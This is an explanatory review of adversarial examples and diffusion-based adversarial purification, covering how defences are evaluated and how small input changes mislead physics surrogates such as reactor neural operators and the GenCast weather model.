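# Adversarial purification for neural networks used in scientific prediction

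## How small input changes mislead a network, and how defences are measured

Adversarial purification aims to protect a neural network from inputs that someone has altered to mislead it. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to examples. The predictor is the network whose output a user wants, such as the name of the object in a photograph or a numerical field like tomorrow's pressure map. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make that output wrong. A purifier alters each input before it reaches the predictor to remove such changes.

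Most of the evidence on purifiers comes from image classification, and their use in scientific prediction is newer. Physics surrogates are fast learned models that stand in for numerical simulations and take sensor readings or gridded fields as input. Small input changes can mislead these models too, including those used for reactors and weather. How far the image results apply to surrogates depends partly on why perturbations work and partly on how researchers measured the defences.

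### The linear case

The simplest predictor multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results: f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. To increase the output as much as possible while changing each input value by at most ε, an attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. Together, these changes raise the output by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), writing the shift as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with n, even though no input value changes by more than ε.

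A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. With weights of size 1 and ε = 0.03, the output moves by 0.03 × 3,072, or about 92. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.7. The attack moves the output about 55 times as far as the random changes, although both change each pixel by the same amount. So a predictor can be steady under sensor noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

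If the input values have a typical size of 1 and their signs are unrelated to the weights, the unperturbed output has a magnitude of about √3,072, or 55, so a change of 92 is more than enough to flip its sign. An ε of 0.018 is sufficient. This threshold shrinks as 1/√n, so inputs with more values are easier to attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried this on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. An ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The images are nearly pure black and white, so people still read them easily even at this ε. For photographs, a much smaller ε can be enough. An ε of 0.007 changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph of a panda. Ordinary image files store each colour value in steps of 1/255, and 0.007 is about the size of one step after the network's own rescaling.

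### Budgets and norms

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change a test allows. An L-infinity budget limits the change to each input value separately. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. Customary budgets are 8/255 (L-infinity) or 0.5 (L2) on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 (L-infinity) on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

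L∞ and L2 budgets aren't interchangeable. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the customary L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, that L2 budget allows a change of only about 2.3/255 per value. For physical data, a budget also means little unless the reader knows how the modeller scaled temperatures, pressures and velocities before feeding them to the network.

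### What carries over to deep networks

For a deep network, which is not a weighted sum, the attacker replaces the signs of the weights in the linear argument with the signs of the loss gradient. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is, and its gradient lists the rates at which the loss changes as each input value changes. Goodfellow and colleagues named this one-step calculation, x + ε·sign(∇L), the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.25, it caused an error rate of 89.4% in a deep network.

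The success of a single step suggested to them that deep networks behave almost linearly. Theory partly supports this. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that networks of fixed depth with random weights are so close to linear that a step along the gradient flips the sign of the output. The required step, relative to the length of the input, shrinks as 1/√n, as in the linear case. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on the network's width and needed near-linearity only along the gradient direction, not in the whole neighbourhood.

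Both proofs concern untrained networks, however, and trained ones look different. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, studied networks made of many linear pieces and calculated exactly where the line from an image to its attacked version passes from one piece to the next. The line crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did, and the gradient along it differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. This is strong evidence against the literal version of the linear explanation.

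No replacement explanation is generally accepted. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. An attacker can then change many overlapping features slightly, and their combined effect outweighs the feature that matters. This is the same linear sum as before, but over features instead of input values. They showed in small artificial networks that more overlap causes more vulnerability, but could not run that experiment on a realistic network. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research.

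To test a defence, it is enough to know that many small, coordinated changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. The gradient is a good guide to how to change each input value, provided the attacker recalculates it as the input changes, since the network is nonlinear. This also applies when the output is not a class label.

### Two kinds of defence

Adversarial training changes the predictor itself by training it on attacked inputs. In the handwritten-digit experiment, it cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained control networks on random noise of the same size, and these still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked images, roughly as the difference between 92 and 1.7 would suggest.

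In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave adversarial training its usual form as a min-max problem. For each training example, an inner loop searches for the perturbation within the budget that produces the highest loss. An outer loop then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary test images and 45.8% under their strongest attack at 8/255.

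Those two percentages are standard accuracy and robust accuracy. Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the system, including any purifier, classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

Purifiers have to compete with adversarial training, which has improved considerably since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 in the RobustBench catalogue of defended models has a standard accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the best figures are 78.80% and 62.12%.

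However, adversarial training reduces standard accuracy. Bunzel compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the dataset and budget. About half of the comparisons used a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. Adversarial training also takes more computation and protects mostly against the kind of attack used in training.

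*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier that adds random noise to an image and then removes it. As the paper explains, the purifier learns what clean data look like without reference to any particular attack or predictor. A laboratory can therefore place it in front of an existing network without retraining that network or guessing what an attacker will do. This is attractive if the laboratory already uses an expensive surrogate.

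A purifier can't distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones, so it alters all of them and can erase real detail along with the perturbation. Evaluations therefore need to report standard accuracy with the purifier switched on.

### The attacks as measuring instruments

A measured robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which a particular attack failed. A better attack might have succeeded on some of those inputs, so the figure is an upper limit on true robustness, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Researchers use four tools for most of these measurements.

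Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps, and after each one it moves the input back inside the perturbation budget if the step took it outside. The robustness it measures depends on the number of steps, the step size and the loss, and a poor choice of any of these makes a defence look more robust than it is.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) adapts PGD to attack defences that behave randomly. A purifier that adds fresh noise on each run gives a different gradient each time, so the attacker averages the gradient over several runs, often 20, before taking a step. Without averaging, the direction of the step may be determined by the noise.

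Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is a way to attack purifiers whose gradient is missing or useless. The attacker runs the real purifier forwards but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Since a purifier's output is close to its input, the approximation can be as crude as "output equals input". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced the technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and used it to break several defences, although each step is only roughly right.

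AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one searches at random without gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

Defences are tested with a suite of attacks because a single attack can fail badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against the first PGD variant but 0.00% against the second, which differs mainly in its loss function. On another model, the smallest-change attack found no adversarial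 examples, while the random search reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that it remains the standard tool behind RobustBench. It can be unsuitable for purifiers with random steps. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) measured DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and got 81.45% with BPDA, 63.60% with AutoAttack and 46.84% with PGD plus EOT. The purifier and the budget were the same each time, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is reported with it.

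### What the attacker knows

In a purifier-blind test, the attacker knows the predictor but not the purifier. In a white-box test, the attacker knows both, including all their weights, and lacks only the random numbers the purifier will draw. Some papers call a purifier-blind test "black-box", but Lee and Kim use that term for an attacker who knows nothing about either part, and "grey-box" for one with partial knowledge.

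The two tests can give very different results, because a purifier-blind attacker tunes the perturbation to the predictor alone, while the system under test is the purifier followed by the predictor. Mądry and colleagues measured a similar mismatch without a purifier. Their adversarially trained network was 50.0% accurate when they ran seven steps of PGD against it directly, and 64.2% accurate when they built the same attack on a separately trained copy. When they built the attack on a copy trained only on ordinary images, accuracy was 86.0%, barely below the 87.3% with no attack. A good purifier-blind score is therefore weak evidence, because it shows protection only against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

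White-box tests can also mislead if the attack is poorly suited to the defence. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied largely on making gradients less useful to the attacker, and attacks designed to get around this broke six of them completely and one partially. Several of the nine were purifiers, which clean the input before it is classified. Accuracy fell to 0% on ImageNet for one purifier and to 9% on CIFAR-10 for another. Since then, claims that a purifier is robust have carried little weight unless it has been tested with an adaptive attack, which is one designed against the particular defence being tested.

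An evaluation shows signs of a spoiled gradient if one-step attacks beat many-step ones, if attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, if raising the perturbation budget doesn't lower accuracy, or if accuracy stays above zero with no limit on the budget. These checks take little compute and apply equally well to a physics surrogate, with error in place of accuracy.

### When the output is a number

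If a classifier's winning class leads by 100, an attack that cuts the lead by 92 doesn't change the predicted class. But if a network outputs the score itself as a numerical prediction, a shift of 92 in the score becomes an error of 92. For numerical predictors, the counterpart of robust accuracy is the error under attack. This is usually the relative L2 error, which is the L2 norm of the difference between prediction and truth divided by the L2 norm of the truth.

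The same applies to any errors the purifier leaves behind. If a purifier for the linear predictor removes the attack perfectly but leaves random errors of 0.03 in each input value, it cuts the error under attack from 92 to about 1.7, but raises the error on every unattacked input from zero to about 1.7. The classifier with a lead of 100 would give the same label throughout, so its standard accuracy would not fall. For a surrogate whose ordinary error is well below 1.7, the purifier might do more harm than good unless attacks are common.

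Wrong answers are also harder to define in scientific prediction than in image classification. Tests on images rely on a small perturbation leaving the true label unchanged, which it nearly always does. But a small change to the initial temperature field changes the weather that follows, sometimes greatly. Error under attack can therefore reflect both a fault in the network and the sensitivity of the physical system. Separating the two requires running the trusted simulation on the perturbed input as well.

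PGD, EOT and BPDA can also be used on surrogates that predict numerical fields, because they need only a loss to increase, such as squared error. AutoAttack can't be used without modification, because its losses compare class scores and one of its attacks searches for the boundary between classes, and a numerical field has neither. Whoever tests a surrogate therefore has to choose the loss, step size and number of steps, which AutoAttack was designed to avoid leaving to the tester.

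### How many test inputs

Strong tests are slow. Lee and Kim used 200 PGD steps with 20 EOT samples per step, which requires 4,000 gradient calculations per image, each passing through the purifier. Like Nie and colleagues, they tested on 512 images instead of the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000.

A small sample makes the score uncertain. If the true accuracy is p and the test uses N randomly chosen images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N):

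| Test images | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 3.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 512 | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on 512 images is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 46% to 54%. When two defences are each tested on their own 512 images, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so a lead of 3 points is little evidence that one defence is better. Testing both on the same images usually reduces this error, because an image that is hard for one defence tends to be hard for the other.

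The plus-or-minus figures in papers often leave out the uncertainty that comes from which test images were sampled. Lee and Kim report 46.84% ± 1.44 for DiffPure, where ±1.44 is the spread over five runs on the same 512 images, so it reflects only the randomness of the purifier and the attack.

There is no such formula for numerical outputs, because the uncertainty depends on how much the error varies from case to case, and a few bad cases can dominate the average. Snapshots from a single simulation also resemble one another, so 500 of them provide less information than 500 independent cases would.

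## Reactor and weather models misled by small input changes

The most detailed demonstration that small input changes can mislead physics surrogates comes from nuclear thermal-hydraulics, the study of how coolant flows through a reactor system and carries heat. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four such models and reported that relative error rose from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. The weakness is real, but those figures include both model faults and changes in output that a perfect simulation would also have predicted.

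### The reactor surrogates

A neural operator is a neural network that maps input functions, such as boundary conditions, to the solution of a physical equation. It computes a solution in milliseconds, whereas each simulation in this study took 45 to 90 minutes. Engineers want to use neural operators in digital twins, which are computer models of working equipment, kept up to date with its sensor readings.

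The four models predict flow in a heat exchanger, a channel in which a fluid exchanges heat with the wall. Each model takes in 102 numbers: the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature, and the heat flux through the wall at 100 points along its length. It predicts the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. Roy and colleagues trained the models on 1,236 simulations and tested them on another 310, where all four had an average error of 1.3% to 1.5%.

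Of the four architectures, MIMONet joins all the inputs into one list and passes it through an ordinary network, while NOMAD multiplies the encoded inputs by the encoded position. S-DeepONet processes the 100 heat-flux values in order, updating a running summary. POD-DeepONet builds each predicted field from 32 fixed patterns taken from the training simulations.

The team searched for harmful changes with an evolutionary method that needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. The search could replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the 102 inputs, and each new value had to lie within one standard deviation of the training average. Individual changes could still be large. For example, the search could move the inlet velocity, which normally lies between 4 and 5 metres per second, from 4.0 to 4.77.

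An attack counted as successful if it changed the prediction by more than 30%. Attacks that replaced one input succeeded on 9% to 25% of the test cases, depending on the architecture, and those that replaced three succeeded on 94.5% of cases for S-DeepONet. The largest error for each architecture ranged from 37% to 63% over all budgets, including attacks on ten inputs, but no one-input attack caused an error as large as 40%.

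Random replacements within the same limits rarely worked. The team tried 50 per test case, and these exceeded the 30% mark on at most 0.6% of cases when one input was replaced and 8.7% when ten were. The team also ran a z-score check, which flags outputs more than three standard deviations from the usual average. Every successful one-input attack passed this check. At most 28% of attacks on three or more inputs passed, and for most combinations of model and budget none did.

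### The effective perturbation dimension

To explain why some architectures fail more easily, Roy and colleagues measured how strongly the whole predicted field responds to a small change in each input. If that sensitivity is sᵢ for input i, the effective perturbation dimension is

d_eff = (s₁ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + … + sₙ²).

The measure d_eff is 1 if a single input has all the influence and 102 if all 102 inputs matter equally. For small changes and under simplifying assumptions, an attacker who can change only one input can provably do at least 1/√d_eff of the damage possible with all of them. This minimum share is 99% for POD-DeepONet, 48% for S-DeepONet and 18% for the other two models.

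| Architecture | d_eff | Success, 1 input | Success, 3 inputs | Success, 10 inputs | Largest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 62.8% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 38.3% |

The measure ranks the architectures well for attacks that change one input. Attacks succeed more often on architectures with a lower dimension, though NOMAD and MIMONet are too close to separate. The ranking fails when attackers can change more inputs, where S-DeepONet is by far the most vulnerable. POD-DeepONet barely responds to its 100 heat-flux inputs, so an attacker who has already changed the inlet reading gains little from changing more. The model's fixed output patterns also limit how far its prediction can move.

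The paper also attributes POD-DeepONet's resilience partly to its low average sensitivity per input (0.0003, against 0.0023 for MIMONet). I don't think this average means much, because for POD-DeepONet it includes 100 inputs with practically no effect.

Multiplying by 102 gives POD-DeepONet a total sensitivity of about 0.03, nearly all of it in one input. MIMONet's total is about 0.23, spread over roughly 32 inputs at 0.007 each. POD-DeepONet's one sensitive input has about four times the influence of a typical sensitive input in MIMONet. The evidence covers only four architectures and one physical problem, so it supports using d_eff to warn about single bad inputs, but not to rank models in general.

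### What a perfect model would have done

A physical problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and changes continuously with the inputs. In many well-posed problems, a small change in the input also produces only a small change in the solution. For example, in slow flow through porous rock, raising the permeability everywhere by 1% lowers the pressure by about 1%. If a small input change greatly alters a model's prediction in such a problem, the model must be wrong. Suppose an altered input moves the prediction by 40% and the true solution by 5%, and the model's error on the original input was 1.5%. Its error on the altered input is then at least 40 − 5 − 1.5 = 33.5%.

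A small change in input can cause a large change in the true solution, even when the solution depends continuously on the input. Some inputs strongly affect the solution. The equations of a chaotic system can be well-posed, yet small differences grow exponentially, so after enough time the true solution may change as much as the prediction does. Flows close to a threshold, such as the onset of turbulence, can also respond sharply.

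The inlet velocity is one of these. For every architecture except S-DeepONet, all successful one-input attacks changed either the inlet velocity or the inlet temperature. If the velocity really rose from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, or about 19%, the pressure drop would rise by roughly 19% to 42%, depending on how much of it came from friction and how much from inertia. Roy and colleagues measured how far each prediction moved from the model's own earlier prediction, without rerunning the simulation at the altered inputs, so their "error" includes any correct response to a faster flow.

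This may also explain the other two findings. The altered predictions may pass the z-score check because they describe an ordinary heat exchanger running at a different speed. Random changes to a single input may fail largely because only 2% of them alter one of the two inlet readings.

The reported 25-fold to 42-fold increase in error also probably compares values in different units. One-input attacks changed the pressure field by 61% to 73% on average, but pressures in the training data span only about 4%, from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals. The attack errors are therefore probably in rescaled units, whereas the paper gives the 1.5% baseline in physical units.

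Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, distinguishes three ways to measure the error caused by a small input change. Let F be the model, G the trusted simulation, x the original input and δ the change. One can compare F(x + δ) with F(x), with G(x) or with G(x + δ). Only the last comparison isolates the model's error, because a perfect model always scores zero on it. A perfect model can show a large error on the other two if δ changes the simulation's output substantially.

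The same distinction limits what we can conclude from the reactor paper's theorem that any sufficiently accurate neural operator must be vulnerable. As the model improves, the "adversarial error" in the proof approaches the sensitivity of the true physical system, which a perfect simulation would also have.

The attacks on S-DeepONet's heat-flux inputs are better evidence of a fault. They cluster at the last few points of the wall, where the flux in every training simulation falls almost to zero. The search had to raise it there to at least 6,285 watts per square metre, and could raise it to 18,891. Three such changes add at most about 6% to the total heat in a mid-range case, yet successful three-input attacks on the heat flux alone moved the prediction by 43% on average. Physics is unlikely to explain so large a shift. A simple explanation is that the last values the network reads have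 the most influence on its running summary. Comparing neighbouring points would expose the altered profiles, because each changed value is normal for the wall as a whole but far too high for its position.

Sun's experiments show that neural operators can fail under the stricter measure, which reruns the simulation on the altered input. In one example using the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow, an attack increased the gap between model and simulation from 34.8 to 263.9, a factor of about 7.6.

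### Tests on other equations and in other sciences

Adesoji and Chen (2022) described *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness for Fourier Neural Operators* as the first study of adversarial robustness in models for scientific discovery. A Fourier neural operator applies learned weights to the frequency components of its input. They used projected gradient descent (PGD) to attack models of Burgers' equation (a simple model of viscous flow), flow through porous material, and the Navier–Stokes equations. In each case, the mean squared difference between the model's output and a numerical solver's grew as the attack was allowed to make larger changes to the input.

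The researchers recognized that each altered input needed a fresh reference solution, but could fully meet this need only for Navier–Stokes. For the other two problems, they searched 5,000 or 10,000 random fields for the one closest to the altered input and used its solution instead. The match was sometimes poor, which could itself have increased the measured error. Squared error for these two problems rose roughly quadratically with the perturbation budget, as expected if the error itself grew in proportion to the budget. For Navier–Stokes, the results section describes the error curve as rising more slowly than the budget, but the conclusion describes it as cubic. The study did more to establish a method than to measure how often the models fail.

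Zhang, Song and colleagues published a broader survey, *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation*, in *Cell Reports Physical Science* in July 2026. They tested models from climate science, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the force that binds quarks) and wireless communications. Small structured input changes destabilised predictions in all five fields. The failures differed between fields, so they argue that each field needs robustness tests built around its own physics.

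The group's earlier preprint, *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), gives figures for the same five fields. Shifting the surface coordinates of an aircraft wing section by 3% in random directions usually left the error in predicted surface pressure below 10%. Shifts of the same size along the gradient nearly always raised it above 10%, sometimes to 20%. In a 5G system that uses a neural network to choose antenna beams, a targeted disturbance of about 5% cut the data rate from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second, eliminating the neural network's advantage over the conventional method.

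Domain-aware testing can require recalculating the correct answers, as in the methane test. The forces in a molecule change when its atoms move, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the quantum-mechanical calculation for every altered position. The network's errors still grew sharply, and more under attack than under random noise. However, the network was trained on only 160 examples, so a better-trained one might do better.

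### A false hurricane from altered observations

Weather is a chaotic system, and forecasting it requires many inputs. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a Google model that predicts the global weather in 12-hour steps. GenCast is itself a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove random noise step by step, but it was still vulnerable. Its input is a global grid of more than five million values, which forecasters assemble from satellites, weather stations and other sources through data assimilation.

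The team added noise to the grid from two days before the target time. The noise was at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, the normal mismatch between a short-range forecast and the assembled grid. The paper's abstract refers to changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the percentages in the experiments describe the strength of noise spread over the whole grid.

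At 100 populated places, with dates drawn from 2022, the largest permitted change had these average effects on the forecast:

- Wind speed rose by 30.7 metres per second, or 111 kilometres per hour, averaged over 12 hours.
- Temperature rose by 24.6 °C.
- Rainfall rose by 221 millimetres over 12 hours.

Creating a false extreme event, meaning one beyond the 99th percentile, took less noise, on average about 0.08% for wind and temperature and less than 0.05% for rain. The attack could also hide real events. It removed the rain predicted for Cyclone Amphan in 2020 and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. An idealised statistical test, given the exact normal noise level, would have caught only about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks.

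Imgrund and colleagues did not run a physics-based forecast on the altered data, so their results can't show how much of the change would also have occurred in the real atmosphere. By common estimates, small errors in large-scale weather take around two days to double, so chaos is unlikely to produce this much change in two days. This suggests that GenCast caused most of it. But the most harmful pattern grows faster than a typical error, and by the linear argument, millions of coordinated changes can have a far larger effect than random errors of the same size.

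### Who could alter the inputs, and what happens when sensors fail

For the reactor models, an attacker would have to change sensor readings on their way to the digital twin. Roy and colleagues assume this access and don't demonstrate it. They cite Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged nuclear equipment through its industrial controllers, as evidence that networks carrying such readings can be breached. The attacker also needs to be able to query the model and know each sensor's normal range, but doesn't need to know the model's weights.

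Weather data come from many more sources. Roughly 100 satellites, run by operators in the United States, Europe, China, India, Japan and elsewhere, provide about 90% of the data used in assimilation. An operator could falsify its own data, or an outsider could compromise a satellite, a transmission or a ground station. The weights of leading weather models are often public. Imgrund and colleagues think such an attack would require a well-resourced group such as a state.

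An attack through satellite data would still be harder than the experiment. The researchers changed the finished grid directly, whereas a satellite operator controls only some of the observations that go into it and would have to anticipate what everyone else's data would contribute. The operator would also have to keep up the deception, because forecasts update at every time step. Checking alarming forecasts against a conventional model would help against invented storms, but not against real storms that had been hidden, because a calm forecast wouldn't trigger the check.

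Random input errors are less likely to match an attack when a model has more inputs. The quantum chromodynamics model in the 2024 preprint has a single input, temperature, so a random error has a 50% chance of pointing in the attack direction. With 100 inputs, the chance that random errors all point in the attack direction is about 1 in 10³⁰. Ordinary noise therefore has mild effects in larger models. *Neural Operator* (2021) reports errors below 10% for a Fourier neural operator on porous flow and Navier–Stokes, with random noise at 10% of the input's maximum. In *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026), perturbations of 1% barely changed the median error on three tasks, while perturbations of 10% multiplied it by 1.3 to 2.5.

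Sensor faults can be systematic rather than random, however. A drifting inlet-velocity sensor pushes one influential input steadily in one direction, as the successful one-input attacks did. The real flow stays the same, so the plant's operators care how far the prediction is from the solution for the true input. The reactor study's measure is close to this, and by that standard its results are worrying even where the model responds correctly to the input it receives. A conventional simulation given the same false reading would also mislead the operators.

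Input cleaning, which *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) applies to neural operators, can help only if the error is detectable from the data. A purifier could remove a spike at the end of a smooth heat-flux profile because the spike is inconsistent with the neighbouring values. It would have no basis for correcting an incorrect inlet velocity of 4.7 metres per second, which is a normal value, unless that value was inconsistent with another reading.

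## DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it

A purifier needs a model of what clean inputs look like, and the natural choice is a generative model, a network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Early purifiers of this kind did badly under adaptive attack. In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used a network that estimates how probable each pixel value is, given the pixels before it. Their purifier works through the image and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16/255 of the original. They reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an ordinary classifier, but they had tried and failed to attack the purifier and classifier together. Athalye and colleagues later succeeded with BPDA and cut the figure to 9%. DiffPure's comparison table lists that score for PixelDefend and 15% for ME-Net, which masks pixels and fills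 them in again.

Defense-GAN replaces an image with the closest one its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found images that the generator can produce and the classifier still mislabels, so even a perfect version of this purifier would leave them unchanged.

Two later purifiers did better. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) used an energy-based model, which assigns low numbers to realistic images and high numbers to unrealistic ones. Its purifier moves the image towards lower numbers in small steps, adding a little random noise in each. It reached 54.90% robust accuracy and 84.12% standard accuracy, but needed about 1,500 steps per image, and 100 steps or fewer gave almost no protection. The purifier in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) needed far fewer steps. It first added random noise larger than the perturbation,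 then cleaned the image with a network trained to remove noise. Without the added noise, it was vulnerable to attacks that estimated gradients through the whole process. With the noise, its robust accuracy was 70.01%, according to DiffPure's table.

In 2022, Nie and colleagues used a complete diffusion model both to add the noise and to remove it. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) appeared the same month with a similar method. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) credits Nie's team as the first but notes another very similar proposal from the same time. *SDEdit* (2021) had already used nearly the same procedure to edit images. Researchers have since adapted the design to medical images, 3D data and audio. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes every diffusion purifier as a pipeline that resizes or tiles the image, adds noise,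 removes it, and passes on the result.

### Diffusion models

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes the standard way to train a diffusion model. A fixed forward process adds a little Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) to an image in each of 1,000 steps, until almost nothing of the image remains. A network then learns to reverse this process. Each round of training picks an image, a step number and some random noise, and mixes the noise into the image at the strength for that step. The network predicts the noise from the mixture, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise.

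To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise. At each step it subtracts part of the noise the network predicts and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. After 1,000 steps, the result resembles a training image.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, rewrote this as a continuous process, with time running from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (almost pure noise). Their version uses the score, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images at a given time, which points in the direction that increases a noisy image's probability fastest. Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score, because the score is the expected noise, negated and rescaled. Once a network can estimate the score at every time, a known equation can be used to run the noising process in reverse.

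### The two steps

DiffPure starts from the input it has to clean, adds noise only up to the purification time-step t*, and runs the reverse process from there. If xₐ is the possibly attacked input and z is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noised input is

x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · z, where α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds).

The function β sets how fast noise enters. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) sets out the usual schedule, in which β rises linearly from 0.1 at time 0 to 20 at time 1, with pixel values between −1 and 1. The integral of β from 0 to t is 9.95t² + 0.1t. As t* grows, α falls from 1 towards 0, which scales down the image's pixel values and increases the noise.

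The second step solves the reverse equation from t* back to 0:

dx = −½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw,

where s is the network's estimate of the score and dw is fresh random noise. Time runs backwards here, so dt is negative. Each small step therefore enlarges the image slightly, moves it along the score and adds a little noise. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, which means 100 network evaluations at t* = 0.1. The classifier then receives the result. They used existing diffusion models and, for most experiments, ordinary classifiers, neither of which had seen an attacked image in training.

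### What the theorems establish

The first theorem in the DiffPure paper supports adding noise. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of attacked ones, and let pₜ and qₜ be the same distributions after noising to time t. The theorem compares them using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, which is zero only when they match. It shows that

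d KL(pₜ‖qₜ)/dt ≤ 0,

with equality only when the two distributions are already the same. The proof finds that the divergence falls at a rate of ½β(t) times the average squared difference between the two scores. So as long as the distributions differ, more noise brings them closer. Running the same reverse process on both can't pull them apart again, so with an accurate score, purified attacked images as a group end up at least as close to clean images as the noised groups were.

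The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can be from the clean image x. With a being the perturbation and γ = ½∫₀ᵗ* β(s) ds, it states that, with a chosen probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + C·√(e^(2γ) − 1) + γ·S.

C depends on the number of input values and the chosen probability. The theorem assumes that the length of the score never exceeds S/2. The second term comes from the random noise in the two steps, and the third from the denoiser's corrections. Both terms grow with t*.

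This bound is very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image attacked at 8/255, ‖a‖ is 3.5 on the −1 to 1 scale. At t* = 0.1 and 99% probability, the second term is about 28, so the bound is at least 31 before counting the third term, about nine times the length of the perturbation. For comparison, a plain grey image is at most 55 away from any CIFAR-10 image. The third term is probably large too, because S must be at least as large as the largest score, and Yoon and colleagues note that scores grow roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level.

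The bound is also smallest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing and the distance is just ‖a‖. Choosing t* by this bound alone would therefore mean no purification, because the bound accounts for the harm that noise does but not for its benefit, which is all that the first theorem describes.

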